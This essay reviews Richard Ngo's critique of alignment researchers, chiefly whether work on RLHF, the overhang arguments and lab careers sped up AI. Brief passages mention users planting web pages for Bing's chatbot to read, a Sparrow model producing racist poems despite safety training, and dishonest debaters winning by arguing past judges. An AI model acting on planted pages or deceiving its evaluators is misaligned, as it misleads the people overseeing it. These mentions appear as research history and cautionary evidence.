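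Christiano considered starting with computer-generated feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. An early attempt with language models in 2017 wasn't promising enough to scale up. Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first language project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and polished the method until it seemed ready for use in products. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to go back to theory.

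### What Christiano thinks it achieved

Christiano still stands behind his work on RLHF. He says it is hard to interest anyone in the subtle failures of RLHF before it has been built and while models still fail in cruder ways. Building it also tests predictions about those failures, and debate, another alignment method, uses much of the same machinery. He also considers the experience of getting things to work valuable in itself. Yudkowsky often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice, but Christiano thinks some of those plans are hardly more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters.

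Christiano doubted that RLHF had done much harm by speeding up AI, writing that it was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He expected safety researchers to account for little of AI's progress, because they were few and weren't trying to speed it up. He also thought that delaying AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want was like lobbying against a better tax code so that the public would hate taxes more.

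In a footnote he added long afterward, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had made him one of the top 100 people speeding up AI, but not one of the top 10. His estimates, which he called wild guesses, were that the work sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020 and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He granted that a few days is a lot for one person, but he didn't think that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did major harm, because so little work on AI risk happened in any given week of 2018.

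That makes sense if safety work grows in response to impressive AI, because then the lost week is an early one, when little safety work was happening. But some preparation, such as training graduate students or passing laws, takes years however impressive the latest model is. For that work, the lost week comes off the end of the time available.

Christiano raised two objections to his own record that he found more serious than RLHF's commercial value. One was that he could have waited. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but they needed a model about 100 times larger. This weakens his case considerably. If someone else would have developed RLHF two years later, his work gave safety researchers a two-year head start on the next step, but they couldn't use most of it until models grew, while a company with a product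 to sell could use RLHF immediately. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) says that, to a first approximation, the next step never came.

His other objection was that people worried about safety had helped to train language models. Amodei has said that OpenAI made its models bigger because they weren't smart enough for RLHF to work on them. Irving told Mallaby that the team struggled to get models to follow instructions, and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". As Ngo understands it, Irving supported this inside OpenAI and Christiano opposed it. If these accounts are right, RLHF may have sped up AI more by giving OpenAI a reason to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 than through its use as a technique. Christiano's estimate of a few days covers his own work, so it leaves out most of what other people did for the sake of RLHF.

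### Would ChatGPT have succeeded without it?

Christiano published his retrospective in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out. According to Ngo, the original version didn't mention ChatGPT. Habryka brought it up in the comments, saying he was very confused that anyone could call RLHF unimportant at that point, when it was almost the only difference he could see between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He had been arguing for two years that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models, and people had replied that if that were true, companies would already be working on it.

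Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to users and made it very easy to try, and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since 2020. He thought the effect "would have been very similar" if OpenAI had used supervised learning instead of RLHF, training the model to copy examples of good conversations. He cited two models that OpenAI released in 2022, the earlier trained with supervised learning and the later with RLHF. In the comparisons he had seen, the RLHF model was better, but only modestly.

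Other commenters pointed out that the earlier model had learned by copying the answers that human reviewers rated highest, which some researchers count as a kind of RLHF. So the comparison shows what the last stage of training added, but it is weaker evidence of what would have happened if nobody had worked on learning from human ratings. The two models may also have differed in other ways.

Ngo's main evidence against Christiano is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by applying RLHF to versions of GPT-3. He quotes OpenAI's report that raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

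How much this proves depends on which GPT-3 the raters saw. OpenAI doesn't mention any extra training in that sentence. If the big model had only learned to predict text, the result shows that some training in following instructions is better than none, which Christiano never denied. Ngo, citing a chart in the paper, says the model also had supervised training. If he is right, the comparison is almost exactly the one Christiano was talking about, and the result counts against his claim.

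Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee, raised a different problem. OpenAI had tuned the small model to please raters like the ones who then judged it, so the model may have partly learned their particular tastes. Ngo at first said this didn't change his point much. When asked why, he conceded that correcting for it could greatly reduce the hundredfold advantage. He still thought it suspicious that Christiano had helped publish such a large effect and then didn't discuss it when he assessed RLHF.

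Microsoft released Bing's chatbot in February 2023, and it soon became notorious for unhinged replies. Habryka thought it showed what happens when a company uses the next best method instead of RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable". But the claim that Bing lacked RLHF was a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen, which Ngo now repeats as fact. Someone in the thread replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. It repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF didn't, so it was a poor example of what good supervised training could do. It could also search the web, and some users were planting pages for it to find.

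One commenter suggested that both men could be partly right, because RLHF may improve a typical answer only slightly and still prevent many of the worst ones. Christiano was relying on comparisons of ordinary performance, but a company deciding whether to put its name on a chatbot worries more about the rare reply that ends up in a newspaper. On that measure, Habryka probably had the stronger argument.

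Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had led to $10 billion of extra investment in AI and that at least half of ChatGPT's impact was due to RLHF. Christiano thought $10 billion was absurd until he learned that Habryka meant it as a share of $200 billion to $500 billion, or an increase of 2% to 5%. He then guessed that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later. Habryka said 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought this money went more directly into building AGI than most AI spending did.

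If RLHF accounts for half of Habryka's figure, it sped up AI by four to eight weeks, compared with the few days in Christiano's footnote. Habryka was estimating the effect RLHF had through ChatGPT, while Christiano was estimating how much difference it made that he worked on RLHF when he did. Both estimates could be right if somebody else would soon have done the work.

### Who else would have done it?

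Christiano was sure that somebody else would have done the same work without him. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, an expert in reinforcement learning, would have used RLHF "or something else equally good" anyway. Habryka wasn't persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held off if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would help sell language models. As evidence, Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at companies that had no connection to Christiano.

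Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, writes that ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the internet. One member of the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". Several safety researchers had joined the WebGPT project because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. A colleague of theirs, commenting under Ngo's essay, remembers telling everyone involved that this was obviously not a good argument.

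The other two companies with similar chatbots in 2022 were Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, and DeepMind, where Irving led the work. So each group could say that another would build a chatbot if it didn't, and the others were mostly safety researchers who could say the same. Tallinn's critics make this point about investors, but it is more convincing here because skilled researchers are harder to replace than money.

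Someone else would probably have managed it, and a delay of some months seems more likely than one of many years. Google already had a capable chatbot without RLHF, and once language models were good enough, companies stood to earn a fortune by making them pleasant to talk to.

### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that holding back RLHF wouldn't have gained much useful time. People would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been slower at first but "faster and more abrupt" once they noticed. This is an overhang argument, which people often misstate. According to this argument, speeding up AI now does make powerful AI arrive sooner, but progress will then be slower *at any given level of ability*, so people have longer to live with nearly dangerous AI before it becomes fully dangerous.

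The argument has three premises:

- Holding back leaves something unused, such as chips, money or easy improvements, which people can later use all at once.
- Using it early doesn't lead people to supply a lot more of it.
- A month is worth more for safety when AI is nearly dangerous than it is beforehand. Christiano thinks most of the effective work will happen then, because researchers can study the serious failures only in systems capable of them.

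An example with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on its middle premise. In this example, "alarming" AI means AI that makes most people take the danger seriously, and each month after it arrives counts three times as much as a month before it.

| Invented case | Months until alarming AI | Further months until dangerous AI | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 72 | 18 | 126 |
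| Push ahead, and spending stays the same | 48 | 36 | 156 |
| Push ahead, and success attracts more spending | 48 | 18 | 102 |

Pushing ahead is clearly better if success doesn't attract more spending, even though dangerous AI comes six months sooner. It is worse than holding back if success attracts enough money to use up the extra 18 months.

According to figures Ngo cites, AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies now spend more on capital projects than the whole world spends on producing oil and gas. Christiano can claim some of this as a success. He had said it would be better for the training run that produces transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since a company already spending $10 billion will find it harder to multiply its spending suddenly. But much of the money came after investors had seen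 from ChatGPT what language models could do, so an early demonstration seems to have increased the supply of chips as well as using up the spare ones.

A commenter defended the argument by saying that the rush for chips would have followed whenever the race began, and that a later rush would have been steeper. That may be true, but the commenter admitted that nobody had worked out how much steeper. Altman's use of the argument was less respectable. Ngo remembers him saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce a possible overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the overhang.

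The prospect of AI automating AI research further weakens the case for using up spare hardware early. If AI systems can rapidly improve the software that runs on existing chips, progress could become very sudden without anyone building another factory. In Ngo's view, the people who hurried to use up spare hardware were in that case hurrying toward the explosion they feared. The reply was that even an explosion driven by software goes more slowly on fewer chips, so it is still better to have it early. This is a good reply in principle, but the spending boom has made chips plentiful. Another commenter said it was too early to be sure, but thought automation would most likely arrive in the next two or three years, just as the hardware supply was growing fastest. That would make the attempt to use up the overhang about as badly timed as possible.

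Ngo doesn't expect a software explosion, but he objects that people who do can't also rely on the old argument. Christiano is presumably one of them, given what he wrote about automated research when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. No statement has surfaced in which he withdraws what he said about overhangs.

Others have become less convinced by the overhang arguments. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic and defends most of Christiano's record, said that they "seem bad or half-baked in retrospect". Another commenter, who had once found them extremely convincing, now thinks that if language models had taken off four years later, better chips wouldn't have made the rush that followed much faster.

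Ngo also noticed that people used overhangs to justify speeding up whichever part of AI they worked on. They assumed that something else would limit progress, and then other safety people found reasons to speed that up too. If people use the same argument to excuse faster algorithms, bigger budgets and more public excitement, little is left to limit progress.

### Irving at DeepMind

When Irving moved to DeepMind, its leaders cared more about training agents in games and simulated worlds than about language. Hassabis thought that words had limited value without experience of the world. Mallaby writes in his biography, in a passage Ngo quotes, that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance" toward language models. Irving knew that OpenAI had models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He wasn't free to say so, but he warned his new colleagues that they needed to do better. In 2020 he and Jack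 Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF.

Hassabis later admitted that he hadn't expected Sparrow to work, because RLHF seemed too easy. After seeing it, he said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." He was comparing RLHF with raw language models, so this doesn't refute Christiano's claim about supervised training. But his initial doubt weakens the claim that others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, because he led the best-funded rival lab and doubted the method until a safety researcher from OpenAI came and demonstrated it.

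Irving left DeepMind for the British government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI* (2024), he says that safety work inside the labs makes AI safer but also speeds up its development. He had hoped the safety benefit would outweigh the acceleration, and he still thinks the arguments for that often hold up, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day". He called it a personal relief to be doing work that he was confident was good overall. He did not call his earlier work a mistake, but his relief suggests that he had doubts about its value.

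He moved mainly because safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself. He told TIME that without enough progress he needed to work on coordination instead. He has since gone back to research. In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that he was leaving the institute for family reasons and that his original reasons for joining still held. In 2026, as cofounder of the new alignment organization Resolution, he told the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow AI down was "now", and that a careful analysis would probably put it some way in the past.

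In the same interview, Irving said his team had trained Sparrow fairly successfully to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions. When they then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote horrible racist poems. He says that experience is part of why he is less confident than many people at the labs that good behavior carries over to new situations. He and Amodei had sketched out this disagreement on a blackboard in 2018 or 2019, before Sparrow, when Amodei expected a model trained to behave well to keep behaving well as it grew. The poems are a small example of the benefit Christiano claimed for RLHF, which is that researchers learned how it fails by building it.

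### Did the simple method have to come first?

Yudkowsky liked some of this work. One commenter told Ngo that Yudkowsky had very much liked the RLHF paper, and another clarified that he had praised the one on summarizing text. He was pleased that the paper recognized the method would break down under too much optimization pressure and measured how much it could take, which he called unprecedented. He was praising a careful experiment, not endorsing RLHF as a route to safe AI.

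It still matters for judging whether the work was unsound at the time. If the field's most famous pessimist was glad somebody had written that paper, the harm can't have been very obvious. Ngo called this surprising and useful evidence, and said it might move him a bit toward the view that RLHF was "a reasonable bet at the time" that only looks bad in hindsight.

Marks goes further. His team works on the problem that RLHF was supposed to lead to, scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily judge. As he read Ngo's account of Christiano's choices, he kept thinking that he would have done the same. He thinks that skipping steps almost always backfires. If researchers had skipped RLHF and gone straight to debate, and it had seemed to work, they wouldn't have known whether the arguing had helped or whether the model had simply benefited from human ratings,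 as it would have under RLHF. To find out, they would have had to go back and build RLHF.

That is good scientific practice, but researchers can learn some things about debate without the simple method. At OpenAI, Barnes ran debates between people about physics problems, with a judge who didn't know the answers. She found that a dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could locate the flaw in it. Irving, who had hired her, told 80,000 Hours that there is still no good solution. This was one of the most important discoveries about debate, and it came from people arguing with each other, without a better chatbot. But Irving also says that today's models can't keep up a debate for more than a couple of turns, so experiments on how AI systems debate had to wait for stronger ones.

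Another commenter replied to Marks that companies will fix any problem customers can see, because they can't sell the product otherwise, so safety researchers who fix it for them only get the company to the next problem sooner. This commenter would rather have used the years before ChatGPT to work on problems that were harder to explain and that no company had a reason to solve. Marks accepts that alignment work nearly always makes AI easier to sell, and thinks this is unavoidable because so many of a model's visible faults are alignment problems. But he thinks buyers care much more about intelligence, and that a very smart model is valuable even when it isn't very well aligned.

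His other main defense is that language models were a safer route to powerful AI than alternatives such as the game-playing agents DeepMind used to favor. Today's models roughly narrate their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also somewhat useful for work that nobody can score automatically, such as investigating why another AI misbehaved. Marks can easily imagine equally capable systems with neither advantage.

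Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than he expected, but he attributes this mostly to luck. He also doubts that people at the labs were sincere when they called language models the safer route. They argued that reinforcement learning is dangerous because it trains a system to pursue a score, whereas a language model starts by imitating people. Yet safety researchers at all three companies built large language models and then applied reinforcement learning to them. Christiano would probably deny that this is inconsistent. He thinks a model trained with RLHF is probably no more dangerous than an equally useful one trained by imitation, but he is unsure and says somebody needs to test this.

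Marks told Ngo that he himself should stop following Christiano's approach if it really had made things worse, and asked for a careful comparison of the good and the harm. Ngo replied that the comparison would depend on counterfactuals that he didn't think anyone could reliably evaluate.

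## Producing the opposite of one's aim: Ngo's charge against alignment researchers

Ngo could decline Marks's request to weigh the good against the harm because his complaint doesn't depend on that comparison. He thinks alignment researchers did roughly the opposite of what they set out to do, and that this is a reason to distrust them whether or not the result was bad. He makes this argument in *What just happened?*, a series that is the most detailed reassessment by anyone who has worked inside the labs. He planned five essays and had published two by late August 2026. No third has surfaced since, nor has a published reply from Christiano, Irving, Amodei, Yudkowsky or Karnofsky, all of whom he criticizes. Christiano did tell Ngo privately that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2, although Mallaby's biography of Hassabis says he favored it.

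### The charge

Ngo's argument runs roughly like this:

1. The field's plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities.
2. Its members instead did a large share of the work that made AI more capable.
3. They justified that work with claims about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can check.
4. Their colleagues hardly ever challenged those claims in public.
5. People who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power, and neither can a community that fails to hold them accountable.

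He calls this tendency pessimization. He means only pressure in the wrong direction, not the worst possible result that the word suggests, just as optimizing something rarely makes it perfect.

The first premise fits some people better than others. Ngo admits that the plan never guided MIRI very much. In 2015 Nate Soares described MIRI's research as work on what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. That has nothing to do with the relative speed of alignment and capabilities. By Ngo's account, that comparison stayed in the background until EA-style thinking, which justifies research by its consequences, spread through the field. So the plan belonged mainly to people who arrived later, many of whom went to work at the labs. That helps his case against them, but it makes it rather unclear whom he is accusing when he refers to "the alignment community."

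Ngo supports the second premise mostly with the history of RLHF and the early chatbots. He adds that Amodei led the effort to scale up GPT-3's training to 10,000 specialized chips. In its first paper, Anthropic announced that it would tackle alignment directly by training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. No such assistant existed yet, so Anthropic had to build one. It was Claude's predecessor, and Ngo finds it absurd to call building it alignment research. He is a little unfair, because nobody can study how an assistant misbehaves without having one. But Anthropic's safety project did begin by building something that any company would have wanted to sell.

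Ngo doesn't take this premise as far as he could. He rejects the claim in *Empire of AI* that only OpenAI could have produced giant language models, because cheaper computing would eventually have made them possible elsewhere.

### Why he doesn't need acceleration to be bad

Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because to know that he would have to reason about consequences on a scale where he doesn't trust himself. He is confident that people who achieve the opposite of their aim shouldn't be trusted with later decisions, even if the result turns out to be good. Those later decisions worry him more than the past ones, because the judgment and integrity of a few people may shape the coming decades, and some of those people come from alignment research.

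Producing the opposite of one's aim is weaker evidence of unreliability when reliable people would often have done the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and that unreliable groups get the reverse of their aim 60% of the time. If reliable groups do so 20% of the time, seeing a reversal raises the chance that a group is unreliable from 50% to 75%. If the task is so treacherous that even reliable groups do so 50% of the time, the chance rises only to about 55%. So although Ngo doesn't have to settle the counterfactual question of whether acceleration was harmful, he still has to answer another one, about how well a better group would have done.

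People can also change their aims. One commenter pointed out that most of the researchers Ngo criticizes thought speeding up AI was bad other things being equal, but that other benefits could outweigh the harm. Somebody who believes that and then speeds up AI hasn't obviously failed by their own standards. Another commenter replied that it matters what the researchers said at the start. If they promised to advance alignment faster, mostly advanced capabilities, and then explained that putting worried people in charge would make up for it, they deserve to lose some credibility. Ngo agreed. The first commenter guessed that Anthropic's founders had argued from the beginning for having people like themselves involved, so less had changed than Ngo thinks. This is hard to check because Amodei published little about his views while he was developing them.

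Ngo cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher whose investment fund, Situational Awareness, put $400 million into relieving a bottleneck in chip production, as an example of safety people speeding up AI. A reader objected that Aschenbrenner openly wants the United States to race ahead, so he is getting what he asked for. Ngo answered that Aschenbrenner had been firmly in the safety camp at OpenAI. Partly from knowing him, Ngo believes Aschenbrenner persuaded himself that calling for a race would be good for safety. The reader quoted passages in which Aschenbrenner plainly argues that the race *should* happen. The charge of pessimization becomes very hard to refute if a sincere change of mind can count as an instance of it.

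### Self-deception and silence

Ngo argues that earnest people ended up here because the future could go in so many ways that anyone who wants a prestigious job can nearly always find a scenario in which taking it helps. The same reasoning can justify almost any project that speeds up AI. He notes that safety advocates in Washington have worked to make it easier for AI researchers to get US visas, and that several people in AI governance have considered starting a Europe-wide AI project because they like European values.

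Colleagues could have corrected this, but they mostly kept quiet. The community tended to treat opponents as mistaken rather than dishonest, and Ngo thinks people were also extremely afraid of criticizing anyone powerful. The community gave Altman, and to a lesser extent Amodei, the benefit of the doubt for years. Ngo can't find any public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while he worked there, only an endorsement of its safety team. He adds that he and most other alignment researchers at OpenAI did no better, and that he singles out Christiano because Christiano was the most influential.

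A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started there in 2018, gave some independent evidence in the comments. When someone asked a DeepMind researcher about the risk of AI wiping out humanity, the company wanted the researcher to dismiss it as unhelpful science-fiction alarmism and move on to health or the climate. Changing this took months of internal argument. The resistance came from middle managers who didn't know enough to see that AGI might be near, and not from the company's leaders. So some of the silence was ordinary corporate caution, which can be explained without self-deception.

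### His own record, and other people's

Ngo includes himself in the charge. While writing *What just happened?* he reread an old LessWrong post that criticized the community's silence about the labs and found he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, and says he is horrified to be reminded how sycophantic he used to be. He joined OpenAI in large part to be close to money, prestige and power. Once there, he accepted Altman's reasons for hurrying because he didn't want to face the possibility that they were insincere. Earlier, at DeepMind, he had helped train characters in game-like worlds to follow instructions, and by his own account was very unproductive.

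Ngo doesn't want much credit for leaving OpenAI, since he left mainly because a team there broke up. He could have stayed, but with less freedom in his research. He thinks he deserves more credit for leaving DeepMind in 2020 to do conceptual work at Cambridge, even though he had less money and prestige then. He promised to say a lot more about his own mistakes in his next two essays, but those haven't appeared, so his account of himself is much less complete than his account of Christiano.

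Ngo complains that hardly any of the people with the most influence over the field have written a retrospective. He names Yudkowsky, Vassar, Karnofsky and Carl Shulman, an early MIRI researcher who is now research director at Situational Awareness. He gives Christiano some credit for writing about RLHF but finds the result very defensive. He says Irving has come closest, with his explanation of why he joined the British government's institute. This seems a fair description of what exists in writing. Karnofsky gave his verdict on the OpenAI grant when an interviewer asked for it, and Yudkowsky's account of 2015 is mostly about what other people did wrong.

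Ngo has already corrected the essay once. He had written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even the paper on scaling laws. Readers pointed out that OpenAI had withheld it for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo withdrew the claim, saying he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from his position as the paper's senior author. This is how he wants other people to behave, but the mistake also shows how easily he can misjudge a person's motives when he works backward from what happened, as he does to reach several of his other conclusions.

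### The rules he proposes

Ngo wants individuals to demand honest public conversations about what happened, and then to decide whom to work for, fund and associate with based on how sincerely people take part. He doesn't want a tribunal, because he thinks the field has no institution reliable enough to run one.

Ngo compares arguments about one's marginal effect to a plan for timing a stock market bubble. An adviser says the market is far too high, but he will invest your money while it's still rising and sell before it falls. Ngo argues that you should be skeptical, partly because everyone else has the same plan and partly because your money makes the bubble bigger. He doesn't trust himself or practically anyone else in the field to reason well about such cases, so he suggests simpler rules.

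One is to act as if you were choosing for many people, not just yourself. Tallinn based a similar idea on functional decision theory, but Ngo's version can hold even if Wei Dai's doubts about that are right, because Ngo has other reasons for it. He argues that people copy what respected colleagues do, that every choice helps to set a norm, and that underestimating your influence is a worse error than overestimating it. He expects that anyone who followed this rule would be less likely to join a company they considered unethical in order to limit the harm it did.

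Another is to name in advance the beliefs on which a complicated decision rests. If events disprove a belief, its holder should admit it, and if the decision comes to rest on something else, they should say so publicly. He wants individuals to do this, since nobody feels responsible for a group statement. In his example, if Anthropic's Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to push capabilities forward, employees and outsiders could have responded properly when the company began pushing them forward. Ngo says no Anthropic employee has publicly resigned over this change. Applying the rule to himself, he names the belief that research is robustly valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and people of high integrity do it. Readers can check whether he sticks to that standard, but it is hard to think of an event that would disprove the belief.

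He also thinks that improving the world sometimes requires giving up money, prestige or power. He says donating to charity or becoming vegan doesn't prove much, because altruism and integrity are different, as Bankman-Fried showed. He prefers examples such as MIRI, which made its research private by default in case it helped advance AI capabilities. He praises a researcher known as Janus, who understood more than a year before most people that language models do better when they write out their reasoning, and didn't publicize it widely.

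Restraint of this kind doesn't always achieve much. Someone who had pressed EleutherAI, which builds open models, to keep quiet about the same technique told Ngo that it was unclear whether this had made any difference, and that they might not do it again. Ngo praises Anthropic for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, but one reader suspects that if Claude had come out first, it would now be the chatbot that grandmothers use, and Anthropic would have far more influence over the public and politicians. The reader asked Ngo whether the world would be better or worse for it, and he doesn't seem to have answered. Holding back may have slowed the race a little, but it also left the fame to OpenAI, whose chief executive Ngo trusts less.

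### Was capabilities work simply easier?

A commenter on the first essay offered a simpler explanation, which was that improving capabilities was much easier than improving alignment, especially while AI was weak, and that any successful warning about AGI will lead some people to race toward it. If so, the field may have made no mistake, because no available strategy would have produced a much better ratio of alignment to capabilities. This matches the earlier example in which even reliable groups go wrong half the time.

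Ngo's best answer came in a different exchange, when he agreed with a commenter who thought that if safety people had all refused to do capabilities work, alignment would be further along at today's level of capability. The commenter estimated that 90% of the safety-minded people at Anthropic were working on capabilities and could have been doing something else. Ngo added that the field had lost track of how its work was meant to serve its goal. In what he calls a very stylized history, MIRI worked directly on the hard parts of alignment, Christiano at OpenAI did work meant to lead to such research, and Amodei scaled up models to help work like Christiano's. People came to regard all of this as alignment, although each step made the connection to the goal more doubtful. This work succeeded because capabilities were easier, but that doesn't explain why people kept calling it alignment.

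Honest disagreement could explain that. Another reader argued that people will, without deceiving themselves, mind faster progress less if they expect AI systems to do most of the alignment research, or if they care more about how good the future is than about the odds of surviving to see it. This reader accepted that safety people had sped up AI, but by two to four years at the very most. Ngo can point to arguments that look inconsistent or self-serving, but people who are sincerely wrong often make such arguments too.

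*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo's first essay, raises the possibility that the safety side was too weak for better behavior to have mattered. Of the political struggles at OpenAI that it lists, it counts only two as wins for the safety side, Musk's exit and the campaign to stop OpenAI from becoming entirely for-profit. The campaign needed pressure from Nobel laureates and two state attorneys general. The other struggles include the creation of the for-profit company, the departure of Amodei's group, the attempt to fire Altman, and the rise and fall of the Superalignment team. If winning such a fight takes half the staff and the safety side has 5%, holding its leaders to account won't change the outcome. Recruiting might, as might a pledge that binds employees only once enough of them have signed it.

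In a comment on the second essay, someone asked Ngo to estimate the chance that a community with more integrity would have saved the Superalignment team. He does not appear to have given one, but he clearly thinks the community had plenty of power. He says the people who thought clearly enough to take AGI seriously contributed orders of magnitude more to capabilities than equally clever researchers who didn't, even when that wasn't their goal. He is extremely optimistic about their influence if the community "stops punching itself in the face". But slowing an industry down takes a different kind of power from speeding it up, because one determined lab can speed it up, while nearly all the labs must agree to slow it down.

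### Nobody sees the steps you don't take

Jan Kulveit agrees with much of Ngo's history but thinks he underestimates how hard his advice is to follow. Kulveit belongs to ACS, a group in Prague that studies the alignment of complex systems. At a retreat in early 2023, its members discussed why language models were bad at acting on their own, including that they lacked a scratchpad for intermediate reasoning, and what might fix this. The ideas looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group wrote nothing up and went back to theory. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Kulveit thinks the group might have grown, and its members become richer and more famous, if it had pursued those ideas. Its funding has improved since the start of 2026, but he says it still got practically no credit for holding back.

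The same problem appears in Ngo's own examples of integrity. He praises Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI, left, and used the attention to warn people about it. Kulveit says that a Kokotajlo with even more foresight would never have joined, and that hardly anybody would then have noticed him or held him up as an example.

One commenter lost patience with this. He wrote that he could probably earn ten times as much in a capabilities job, but would much rather not die. Kulveit believed him, and said he knew perhaps tens of people who could think that way. In Kulveit's view, most people wouldn't knowingly help to kill everyone for money, but their beliefs shift until the well-paid job seems harmless or even useful, and intelligence only gives them better excuses. He would rather change what the field rewards than count on people to sacrifice themselves.

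Ngo accepted most of this, but said he wasn't trying to turn the whole field around. He is writing for people who are nearly able to resist these pressures, and he expects groups that give credit for restraint, as the early rationalists did, to do better in the long run, even if they stay small at first. He also thinks LessWrong would have listened to someone who made his points five or ten years earlier, since it rewards good writing by unknown people. But he pointed out that Hoffman, who criticized the OpenAI grant in 2017, was more or less that person, and that the wider community hardly noticed.

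Giving credit for restraint is also difficult in practice, because anyone can claim to have kept a brilliant idea to themselves. One commenter suggested publishing a digital fingerprint of the idea, which reveals nothing until its owner produces the matching text. Another had considered this and decided that proving the idea was good would take a lot of writing and perhaps some experiments, which is too much work for an idea you don't plan to pursue.

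A reader who thought the community favors people from the labs searched YouTube for Ngo and found many talks and podcasts. A search for Scott Garrabrant, a theorist whom Ngo greatly admires, turned up only a couple of presentations. Habryka answered that among the people around him, having worked at a lab hurts your reputation quite a bit, and Garrabrant is very well respected. So at least one circle already gives the kind of credit Ngo wants. But esteem in a small circle doesn't fund much research, and Kulveit's group had lacked money, among other things.

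Kulveit also said that Ngo's audience and his freedom to work on whatever interests him come partly from DeepMind and OpenAI. Ngo agreed, and said this should make people more skeptical of him and his advice. He said he might be recommending what would have been right for his past self, and that others could overdo it. He doubts that advice alone would have persuaded his past self, who needed to watch from the inside as a prestigious institution failed, and to have a lot of money. Another commenter thought Ngo's contrarian essays had probably brought him more respect than OpenAI did, so he might still be following his incentives.

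This weakens Ngo's recommendation, though it doesn't make his premises false. He is asking people to turn down an experience, but he says he learned why they should by having it himself. He answers that people don't reliably learn this from the experience. He thinks most alignment people at OpenAI became worse at dealing with manipulation and deceit while they were there.

### Choosing without counterfactuals

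Ngo wants the community to assume by default that people are rationalizing when they appeal to counterfactuals that are very hard to evaluate. He would make an exception for people who have shown enough integrity that others can be confident they would blow the whistle on their employer or publicly object to their boss's research strategy.

A commenter replied that reasoning about counterfactuals is hard and rationalization is probably not rare, but that there is no great alternative, because anyone choosing between two jobs has to think about what will happen in each case. The commenter would rather have many people earnestly trying to work that out, with some self-deception, than a community that enforces norms so strict that they rule out plausible ways of doing good. Ngo compared the alignment field to researchers who admit that AI is dangerous, say they can't see what to do about it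 and go back to work. He said it was their job to find an alternative, or else to "go sit on a beach somewhere". The commenter thought the field's work did more good than harm, so it would be a loss if everyone stopped.

Ngo's substitute doesn't remove the difficulty. Someone in the thread argued that if everyone who is frightened of AI leaves the labs, only people who aren't frightened will be left to build it. Another reader pointed out that the first commenter was using Ngo's own rule of choosing for many people to reach the opposite conclusion. To apply the rule, you have to imagine what would happen if many people acted differently, which is harder than imagining the effect of one person's choice.

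People can also interpret simple moral rules to suit themselves. One commenter on the first essay noted that people who agree that integrity is very important can still disagree strongly about what it requires. The reply was that a community that adopts particular rules early will find them awkward to change later, when a tempting job or investment comes along. Someone who judges by consequences can cite new evidence for changing course, and nobody will know whether the evidence or the temptation changed their mind. That seems to be the best argument for Ngo's approach. It supports his demand that people state their reasons in advance better than it supports his distrust of counterfactuals, because a published forecast may be badly wrong but its author can't quietly adjust it afterward.

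### Weapons engineers before 1914

Ngo and Marks understood each other best when they talked about the First World War. Ngo said that each country's leaders probably had fairly sensible reasons for arming, and that the madness was visible only from a distance. Marks objected that the comparison applied mainly to people who want their favorite company to win. He asked about medics who treat the wounded while wishing the war would stop, or engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this will also help their army fight.

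Ngo loved the second comparison and extended it. In his version, by 1905 a group of people who foresee the war have talked so much about the power of modern weapons that several governments have set up new research departments. Some of the group's leaders join these departments to work on targeting, and their weapons are so accurate that they attract hundreds of billions of dollars. Young people who want to prevent the war now routinely go into targeting, since each improvement should save some civilians. Ngo says that such a group is finished, even if many of its members are sincere, because nobody can tell them from those who are fooling themselves or lying. He says it can recover only if enough of its members are willing to work out what went wrong.

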